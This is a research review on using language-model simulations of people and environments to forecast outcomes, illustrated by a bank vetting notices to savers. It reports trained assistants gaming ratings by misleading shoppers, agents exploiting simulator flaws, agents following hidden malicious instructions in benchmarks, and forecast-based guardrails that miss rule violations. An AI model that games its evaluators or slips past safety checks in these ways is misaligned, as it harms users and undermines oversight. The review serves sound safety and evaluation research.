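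*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examines whether models that give realistic answers also estimate effects accurately. It uses an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their actions. Three small language models, all well behind current ones, simulated the participants. Their answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as two ordinary regressions (23 to 24). But their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the accuracy of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the effects (a correlation of 0.10).

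Li and Ji then chose a prompt the way a bank might have to, by comparing simulated answers with those of people who had received no treatment. The prompt that matched best included examples of similar people's answers, but it made the estimated treatment effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A bank that tuned its simulated savers to match behavior in ordinary weeks could likewise make them worse at forecasting the effect of a notice.

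One reason is that the simulated people acted on their beliefs much more reliably than real people did. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in the simulation that used a GPT model. Many savers who say they are worried won't move their money, so a simulator in which worried savers withdraw theirs would overestimate the effect of an alarming notice. This can't be the whole explanation, because telling the model that beliefs and actions are only loosely connected improved its estimates for some treatments and made others worse.

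Language models do better at ranking treatments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants under each condition, then compared the answers between conditions to predict the effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. Correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once.

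The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary on the study by Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. The exaggeration was much greater in the interview study. Across its five experiments, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, but were typically 4.9 times too large for simulated people built from interviews and surveys and 8.2 times too large for those built from demographic facts.

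The bank cannot correct the simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number, because the exaggeration is not constant. In one of the five experiments, the real effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The simulation based on demographic facts gave 0.23, and the one based on surveys gave −0.16, which would stay negative after the division.

Small effects also make it easy to overrate a simulator. A common test counts a simulated effect as correct if it is within a set margin of the human effect, after allowing for sampling error. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) applied this test to the 70 experiments again, comparing GPT-4 with a forecast of zero effect every time. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, the zero forecast would also have passed 72% of the tests that GPT-4 passed. GPT-4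 passed 16 tests that the zero forecast failed, compared with 1.6 expected from a simulator that didn't respond to the treatments. GPT-4 therefore had real predictive ability, but much less than its passes suggest.

The success rate also depends on the question. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 experiments in everyday settings with 78% accuracy, but found that questions involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas could be seriously difficult. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a notice from the bank might calm most savers but frighten those who have lost money before, and the bank particularly needs to know about the frightened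 savers.

### From convincing people to a working society

The studies so far test simulated people one at a time, but a bank run depends on how people affect each other. Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 review covers 35 papers in which people simulated by language models interact. Fifteen relied solely on subjective validation, such as judges rating how believable the behaviour looked or the researchers noting a resemblance to a known social pattern. It was the only main technique in 22. Some papers had a language model do the judging. None of the 35 carried out the sensitivity analysis needed to show which assumptions drive the results, and most relied on a single run. The review's search ended in March 2025, and the field has grown a lot since, so these proportions may be out of date.

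Larooij and Törnberg also object to what the stricter studies measured. A team that wants to test a social network's feed might check that simulated posts resemble real ones, even though the result depends on who reacts to whom and when. One of the reviewed simulations reproduced the herd effect, in which people follow an earlier like or dislike, but its simulated people followed the herd more than real people do. Such an error grows quickly in the formula for imitation among savers. Model B's total rises from 12% to 20% if every 100 withdrawals prompt 85 more instead of 75.

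Too little variety can cause the opposite error. In a group of ten savers, one might withdraw without any encouragement, another once one person has withdrawn, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up withdrawing, and their average threshold is 4.5 earlier withdrawals. A simulator might get this average right but move every saver's threshold 30% closer to it, as in the simulations with 70% of the human spread. The most nervous saver then waits for 1.35 others, so nobody goes first. The simulator wrongly predicts no withdrawals, even though each simulated saver is believable individually.

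*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* adds that social outcomes depend on what people get to see, what institutions allow, and the order in which everyone acts, as well as on conversation. If the ten real savers all decide at the same moment once a day, one more withdraws each day, so only four have withdrawn after four days. If they decide one after another, starting with the most nervous, all ten withdraw on the first morning. A modeller might choose between these schedules for convenience and not report the choice.

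The paper therefore recommends that modellers specify the environment and its rules explicitly, particularly when testing interventions. For example, the bank might stagger its notice to avoid overloading the app. A simulation made only of conversations has no app to overload, so the modeller can represent the plan only by telling the simulated savers about it. The savers may then react to the announcement, while the simulation leaves out the plan's actual benefit, which is a lighter load on the app.

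One solution is a hybrid, in which ordinary code runs the app, the accounts and the flow of news, and a language model makes only the decisions that depend on language. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates the market in AI systems this way. Fixed rules determine scores and consumers' choices, while language models play companies, funders and a regulator. The researchers can also replace the language models with simple rules to see what the models contribute. They use the simulation to generate hypotheses and don't claim that it can make predictions. Taillandier and colleagues also favour hybrids, but warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes simulated people seem credible even though nobody has tested them properly.

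### The case for using them anyway

Defenders expect many of these faults to shrink. In Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, the researcher Anthis predicts that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. The revised interview study gives this view some support. Compared with using demographic facts alone, interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap to human data on the typical distortion, and fine-tuning closed 69%. But neither reduced the unrealistic rationality of the simulated people's choices in the economic games. Newer models aren't always better. With demographic facts alone, the older GPT-4o had much less of a problem with missing variety than Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5, and never got the average correlation above 0.232.

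The best evidence for the defenders comes from asking a language model to predict an effect directly, without simulating anybody. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, almost all of them randomised, and scored their forecasts against results released after each model's cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also reasonably accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83%.

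Memory is unlikely to explain these results, because Vivalt excluded papers whose findings were already public, and the models still beat the benchmark when she removed up to half of the papers they had forecast best. She also argues that forecasts only have to improve on what decision-makers would otherwise use, since they often have no randomised trial to consult. Human forecasts still helped in the 70-experiment study, where combining them with GPT-4's predictions was more accurate than using either alone.

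Taillandier and colleagues accept language-model simulations for games and for exploring ideas, but consider precise numerical forecasts unsupported. Vivalt's results suggest this is too strict for forecasts of the effect of a single, well-described treatment, but they don't show that a simulated society can forecast a bank run. Her sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast, and a few badly forecast papers account for much of the squared error. For ordinary notices, a bank might do better to ask a language model for the effect directly, and simulate savers only for plans where people influence one another.

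### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can start by changing the language model and keeping everything else the same. In Bojić's study, the choice of model shifted accuracy by 13 percentage points. If one model forecasts a quiet weekend and another forecasts a rush, the verdict depends on which supplier the bank chose. Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement because they share much of their training text. Bickley notes that suppliers can also change a model without notice, making earlier checks out of date.

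Rewording the prompts shows whether the simulated savers respond to meaning rather than wording. The reviewer first reruns the original prompt several times to see how much the forecast varies by chance. Paraphrasing the notice or the savers' descriptions should then change the forecast no more than chance does, while changing the meaning should change it a lot. Li and Ji tested three treatments this way, each with a paraphrase, a version with the persuasive content removed, and a version that argued the opposite. The simulated people's attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but their actions followed no consistent pattern. For the bank, the reviewer could replace "transfers may be slow" with "the bank may run short of cash". If simulated withdrawals hardly rise, the simulator can't be relied on to detect an alarming notice.

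The reviewer needs human data to check the spread of answers, and a survey of a few hundred savers would be a start. The simulated savers should match the survey's average and standard deviation, and include about the same share of very worried people. The reviewer should also run the simulation without any personal details to see how much the 400,000 descriptions affect the answers.

The most useful check is to compare the simulated people's responses with the results of an experiment that the language model can't have read about. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic published experiment, but not in an unpublished one. The bank probably has old, unpublished trials of its letters that it could use for this check.

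Before using one of these trials, the reviewer should check that it can distinguish a good simulator from a useless one. Suppose the bank sent a letter to 10,000 savers and nothing to another 10,000, and 4.5% of the first group and 4.0% of the second withdrew money. The 90% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.03 to 0.97 points. If the reviewer accepts errors of up to 1 point, a simulator that always predicts zero effect will pass. If withdrawals had instead risen from 4% to 7%, the interval would be about 2.5 to 3.5 points, and that simulator would fail. The reviewer needs several trials with large effects like this, and also some in which the letter clearly did almost nothing, because those will catch a simulator that exaggerates every effect.

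## Choosing plans by their simulated scores

Suppose the bank's simulator passes these checks and its errors average zero. The bank asks the agent for 100 drafts of the notice, scores them all, and sends the highest-scoring one. That draft's score will probably be too high, because a draft can come first either by being good or because the simulator scored it too high, and usually both reasons apply.

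### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, it overstates the value by 1.54 on average.

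Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option's estimate can't be too low on average, and will be too high unless the truly best option is always chosen. The estimate for the best option is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, while its true value can't be higher than the best option's.

The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. The original paper put this disappointment at only 0.22 because of a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader drew their attention to the figures.

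The bank's drafts also differ in true value. Suppose true values and errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score is the true value plus the error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each makes up half of the top score on average, and the top-scoring draft's true value averages only 1.77.

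| Drafts scored | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Scoring more drafts still gives the bank a better notice here, but it also makes the winning score more misleading. If the bank requires a value of at least 3, a draft that scores 3.5 will pass, even though there is only about a 4% chance that its true value is at least 3.

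### Shrinking the scores

The standard correction is to move each score towards the value that the bank would have expected before running the simulator. If true values have a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σᵥ*, and errors have a standard deviation of *σₑ*, the best estimate of the true value *v* after seeing a score *s* is

$$E[v \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

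For the bank's drafts, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the correction halves each score and turns 3.55 into 1.77. The same draft still wins, but its score no longer exceeds the limit of 3. Shrinking the scores can also change the winner if some are more reliable than others. A draft of an unfamiliar kind might score 3.0 with an error of 1, which shrinks to 1.5. A routine draft that scores 2.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 2.0, so it should win.

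The correction requires knowing how large the errors are. If the scores have a variance of 5, the true values could have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors 1, or the other way round. The scores look the same in both cases, but the correct fraction is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so a top score of 5.6 should shrink to either 4.5 or 1.1. Ben-Haim raises this objection by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Running the simulator again reveals only the part of the error that comes from random variation in its output, because every run repeats any mistake in its rules.

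Shrinking works better when the errors come from a known source. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) presents a method that adjusts the amount of shrinking for each result. In tests at Meta, the method reduced bias more than existing ones, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a randomised experiment provides a standard error for each result, and a simulator has no equivalent for its mistakes about people.

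If the simulator instead overrates all 100 drafts equally, the shared error doesn't change their ranking, as with Simulator X. Selection then adds no bias, so halving the scores is the wrong correction. When errors are entirely shared and average zero, the winning draft is worth 2.51 on average, but halving its score gives an average estimate of about 1.25.

An error shared by only one kind of plan is more dangerous. Suppose 20 of the 100 drafts show savers what other savers are doing, and the simulator overrates each of these by 3 on top of its usual random error. One of the 20 will almost always win, with an average score of about 5.6. Halving this gives 2.8, more than twice the winner's average true value of 1.3.

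### Training an agent against a simulator

Training an agent to score well in a simulator selects much more strongly than picking the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, because training repeatedly adjusts the agent's behaviour towards whatever scores well. Training is therefore more likely to reach situations where the simulator is badly wrong.

If a simulator has a rare but large flaw, searching through more drafts can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that 1% of drafts trigger a fault that adds 10 to their scores. A draft that triggers the fault will almost always win, although it is usually no better than a draft picked at random. The chance that at least one draft triggers it is about 10% with 10 drafts and 63% with 100. As a result, the winner's true value averages about 1.0 with 10 drafts but only 0.8 with 100.

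The classic example of an agent exploiting a simulator's errors during training comes from *World Models*. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 plays of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and trained a model to predict what would happen next. They then trained an agent entirely inside this learned game. In some runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

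The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. With the learned game's randomness at its lowest setting, the agent averaged 2,086 there and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 for random moves. At that setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. The gap was therefore not all due to clever exploitation.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found that measurements taken inside the simulator can miss such a failure. Kieto trained a player in a simulator of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, using the real game only to collect data and test the player. In early runs, the player reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator tracked this collapse. The player was learning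 to avoid fights, a behavior the simulator rewarded too generously.

This simulator predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on the games used to build it, but 1.79 times the real number on the final player's own games. Similarly, a simulator that the bank validates on ordinary notices may be much less accurate on the notices that score highest in a search.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust simulated scores. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy, or way of acting, above another that is actually better. If an agent can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial cases and models that rank all policies correctly. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that the model is unexploitable either.

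The paper also calculates a safe horizon, within which large reversals can't happen:

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

*δ* is the largest error in the model's probability for what happens next, and each step is worth between 0 and 1. Within *H* steps, the model and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than *ε*. If *ε* is 1, this safe horizon is 11 steps when the probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, and six steps when they are off by up to four. The result shows when such a reversal could exist, but not whether training would find it. The bank also can't measure *δ*, because *δ* is the worst error over every possible situation.

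Training in a simulator can still work well. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the predicted and actual results were close on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the horizon was short and the system replanned at every step. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a benchmark of office tasks on which training in a simulated environment beat training in the real one, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more consistent.

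The evidence is less favourable when simulated people replace real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. Training with a language model told to play a user raised the assistant's simulated reward, but the trained assistant's win rate against the original was only 51%. The win rate was 58% when the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

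### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

A simulator can also correct a bias in how people rate an agent. Developers often train assistants on ratings that users give right after a conversation. These ratings depend on what users expect to happen, so an assistant can earn a better rating by making users too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

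In their shopping setting, a customer chooses between three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, a language model playing the customer decides what to buy, if anything. The simulated customer then rates the service, either immediately (ordinary feedback) or after learning whether the purchase meets the requirement (hindsight feedback).

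The settings for restaurant recommendations and course advice work the same way. Each setting had 10,000 training examples, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model acted as customer, world model and evaluator. Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,438 scores 0.77.

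Their theoretical argument has two parts. First, the simulator's beliefs about the world can be kept separate from the conversation by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The simulator may still be wrong about the television, but the assistant can't change that error by describing the television more attractively. Second, if the evaluator sees *N* steps of what follows, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is within

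$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where *γ* is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and *r* is the reward at each step. With *γ* = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when *N* is 0, 3.1 when *N* is 10, and 0.05 when *N* is 50. It covers only the error from stopping the simulation early and assumes that the steps shown are correct.

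In simulation, training a Llama-2 shopping assistant on immediate ratings made users rate it highly even though it harmed them. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating was 0.97 and its true utility was −0.71. After training with hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. Utility still rose to 0.12 when the simulator was a weaker model, the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter one. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate ratings also increased satisfaction while reducing utility, and training with hindsight raised utility. On separate tests for false statements, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3 assistant, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

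Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping assistants in ten scenarios. The participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
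| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that people benefit from an assistant trained on simulated outcomes, because the two groups were almost equally satisfied at first and differed sharply afterwards. But the assistants gave prewritten answers, and the study covered only shopping. The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate, since it depended on a product's listed features rather than on how a crowd would react.

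One failure shows why it matters which outcomes the evaluator sees. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained assistant said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. A customer who bought the $950 model would learn that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to this missing information. They also tested a version that reveals the full set of outcomes.

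### When the errors depend on the plan

The assumption that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant says is plausible for a television, because its resolution is the same however anyone describes it. But the assistant may still benefit from errors it can't change. If the simulator consistently and wrongly predicts that expensive televisions have 8K resolution, training will reward the assistant for recommending them. Errors that vary randomly between products do less damage, because the assistant can't learn a general rule for exploiting them.

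The assumption also doesn't cover the customer's decision, which has to depend on the conversation. If simulated customers are easier to persuade than real ones, that error will vary with the advice. Liang and colleagues checked this in a separate study of ten scenarios, where the simulated customers' actions matched people's 95% of the time.

A system that vets the bank's notice can't meet the condition by leaving out the agent's words, because the bank wants to know how savers will react to those words. If the simulator underestimates how alarming a calmly worded warning is, it will score calm drafts too highly, and the search will favour them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with simulated users that tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes. Training can then reward the assistant for winning their approval without completing the task.

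A simulator's errors can also depend on how much a plan changes the environment. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading language models as simulators, and they were much less accurate for operations that change the environment's state than for those that don't. The bank's forecast for sending no notice may therefore be more reliable than its forecast for sending one, in which case the errors won't cancel when the bank subtracts one forecast from the other.

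A hybrid simulator limits the problem if its language model estimates only how worried the notice makes each saver, and the rest of the simulation never uses the text. The wording can still affect the error in that estimate, but the bank can check the estimate with a survey.

### Comparing the remedies

Scoring fewer drafts is the simplest remedy, but often a poor one. With independent bell-curve errors, cutting the search from 100 drafts to 10 reduces the average overestimate from 1.77 to 1.09, but lowers the winner's true value by just as much. The bank would do better to score all 100 and shrink the scores. A smaller search helps mainly when the simulator has rare, large flaws. Either way, the number of drafts has to include those the agent discarded after seeing their scores.

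If one simulator is used to choose a plan and another to check it, the second score is an unbiased estimate of the plan's value as long as the two simulators' errors are independent. The top-scoring draft of 100 would average 3.55 on the first simulator and 1.77 on the second, which matches its average true value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score averages 2.66, so half the overestimate remains. The bias also returns if the bank checks drafts in order of their first score until one passes the second simulator, because the bank is then using both scores to choose.

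If the bank chose by the average of both scores instead of keeping one simulator for checking, the chosen plan's true value would rise from 1.77 to 2.05, but the bank would have no independent score for it. For a plan that could do serious harm, the independent check probably matters more than the slightly better choice.

Two experiments with simulated users support testing agents on simulators they weren't trained with. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with role-playing simulated users. These assistants did much worse with a simulated user based on human messages, which was consistent with their poor results with people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user beat those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine other simulated users. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the training simulator, but all nine could misrepresent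 people in the same way.

A penalty for uncertainty lowers a plan's score when several simulators disagree about it. Suppose three simulators give one plan scores of 5, 4 and 0, and all give another plan 2.5. The first plan has the higher average, 3, but subtracting the standard deviation of its scores leaves 0.84, so the second plan wins. The penalty doesn't help when every simulator makes the same mistake, because the penalty is then zero. It can also be too strict. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding which simulated experience to use for training, since a strict threshold discards useful experience and a loose one admits situations the model can't predict.

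Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment shows how much the setting matters. They made the learned game harder to exploit by increasing its randomness, which raised the agent's real score from 193 to 1,092, but a further increase lowered the score to 753. They found the best setting by testing agents in the real game. The bank would also need real outcomes to set its penalty.

Fresh data can repair the simulator where selection has exposed its errors. Kieto started with a player that won 53% of its real games and trained it further in two fixed simulators. It ended at 49% with the original simulator and 58% with one retrained on games played by recent versions of the player. Kieto's full system, which kept retraining the simulator and also penalised the player for straying from the best version so far, reached 70%. (These figures are for one side of the game's map. The player never won from the other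 side, and neither did its opponent when it played against itself.)

Selection can inflate scores in real tests too. The player that looked best before this system started had won 45% of the games used for selection, but only 34% of the games Kieto had set aside for the final report.

Kieto's project used about 46,000 real games, while the bank might send 200 notices a year. The bank can still compare the winning scores with what happened after it sent those notices. If it could measure each notice's true value exactly, 25 notices from similar searches would be enough to estimate the average overestimate of 1.77 to within about 0.3. It could then subtract its estimate from future winning scores without knowing what caused the errors. In practice it would need more notices, because each outcome also depends on chance. If none of those notices caused a run on the bank, the correction would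 be based only on ordinary weeks, and the simulator could still be underestimating the risk of a run.

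## Deciding what authority the forecast should have

A simulator that underestimates the risk of a run can still help the bank, as long as nobody relies on its forecast for something the simulator can't predict. The bank could let the forecast block plans, treat it as advice, or use the simulator only to list possible failures for people to investigate. Researchers have recently tested blocking and advice on AI agents, while the case for listing failures comes mainly from people who model societies.

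### Blocking an action on a forecast

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for computer-using agents, which operate ordinary programs by clicking and typing. In one of its examples, an agent gets a software project running by changing the computer's main version of the programming language Python. The project works, but other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system. A check based only on what is on the screen would probably allow the change.

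Before the task, a language model reads the relevant safety documents and turns them into a list of rules without duplicates, including a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. Whenever the agent proposes an action, SafePred gives a language model the action, a description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. The model predicts what will immediately change on the screen and whether the action will help the task, obstruct it or do something hard to reverse. It then lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the violations into a risk score.

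If the score is no higher than a preset threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a safer suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action for SafePred to check, up to a set number of times. SafePred makes its long-term prediction in a single judgement instead of simulating each later step, because Chen and colleagues think step-by-step forecasts are unreliable when the screen may change or an attacker may interfere.

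SafePred was tested on two benchmarks with an agent built on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. OS-Harm sets tasks in desktop programs, where the agent may misbehave on its own or come across hidden malicious instructions. WASP tests whether web agents obey such instructions. The table includes HarmonyGuard, an existing check that doesn't predict the consequences of actions.

| | OS-Harm: tasks with no rule broken | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: tasks with no rule broken | WASP: tasks completed |
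|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent completed more tasks with SafePred than without it, which is unusual for a safety check. SafePred's explanations and revised plans probably helped the agent keep working. Chen and colleagues also had each check label single steps from recorded WASP runs. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a task with 20 safe steps has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. On OS-Harm, the agent used nearly twice as much text with SafePred as without it and took about three times as long.

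The evidence on delayed harm, which is the reason for looking ahead, is much thinner. Chen and colleagues picked out 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or changed access permissions. Without any check, the agent followed the rules in 41 of them (93.2%), so SafePred could prevent at most three violations. It prevented all three, as did a general safety prompt, but with that prompt the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

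### Binding forecasts and advice compared

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much authority such a forecast should have by comparing agents in three settings. In the first, the agent received no forecast. In the advisory setting, it could ask for a forecast of any action and was free to ignore it. In the binding setting, which follows SafePred's design, a check could block an action, and the agent then had to propose another.

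Four language models played the agent, and in the main tests each also made its own forecasts. One environment, HarnessAudit, has digital tasks such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and records the agent may use and what it may disclose. The other, IS-Bench, has simulated household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan, which the agent should switch off first. Each cell below gives the results with no forecast, with advice and with a binding check.

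| Acting model | HarnessAudit: safety (0–100) | HarnessAudit: task completion (0–100) | IS-Bench: tasks completed and confirmed safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
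| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The binding check raised the HarnessAudit safety score of all four models by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But it reduced GLM's task completion by 8 points and GPT's by 5. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini, and the other three models completed fewer tasks safely than with no forecast.

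Advice made little consistent difference. Some of the changes may be noise, because the Qwen agent's safety score varied even without forecasts, at 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs. Qwen's decline with advice seems less likely to be noise, because it recurred when Gemini and DeepSeek models made the forecasts, with drops of 3 to 6 points in all three comparisons.

The binding check also used about 6.3 times as much text per task as running without a forecast in HarnessAudit, and 3.2 times as much in IS-Bench. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a later guardrail, likewise lists the resources used per action as a weakness of asking a language model to look ahead.

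Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately, using seven prediction models and recordings of earlier runs. The models predicted whether a particular action would break a rule, up to six actions ahead in HarnessAudit and three in IS-Bench. Several missed many more violations when they had to look beyond the immediate action, though their overall accuracy could still look good because most actions are harmless. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built to simulate agents' environments, caught a fairly steady share of violations as the horizon grew. Even so, six actions is a very short horizon compared with the months over which savers might stop opening fraud warnings.

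### Whether the agent uses what the forecast says

To find out what produced the safety gains, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts in the binding setting in five ways. Four of them kept the decision to block or allow the action but deleted the accompanying text, damaged it, or replaced it with unrelated sentences or filler. When unrelated text replaced the proper explanations, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

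The check was still using the real risk judgements to block actions, so this result doesn't show that the forecasts are unimportant. It suggests that for Qwen, blocking produced most of the safety gain and the explanations mainly helped the agent finish its work. Gemini did worse on both safety and completion when the explanatory text was deleted, damaged or irrelevant, so the explanations did matter for its safety.

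The fifth corruption reversed the judgement, so the check blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed check blocks most of what an agent tries to do, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A check that blocked every notice would never cause a bank run either, so the bank should always report safety and completion together.

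Another test replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but left Qwen's almost unchanged, at 84.7. Better forecasts would therefore help some agents, but they wouldn't remove all violations, because checking one action doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle later ones safely.

The recorded reasoning shows how forecasts can go wrong in both the advisory and binding settings. In the advisory setting, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The forecast put the risk at zero, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluator found that it had broken a rule about access to a neighbouring case. In the binding setting, an agent wanted to pour water near a live power strip. The forecast check blocked this and suggested switching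 the strip off, but the strip had no working switch in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, nothing about the strip had changed, but the forecast put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The action went ahead and failed the safety check.

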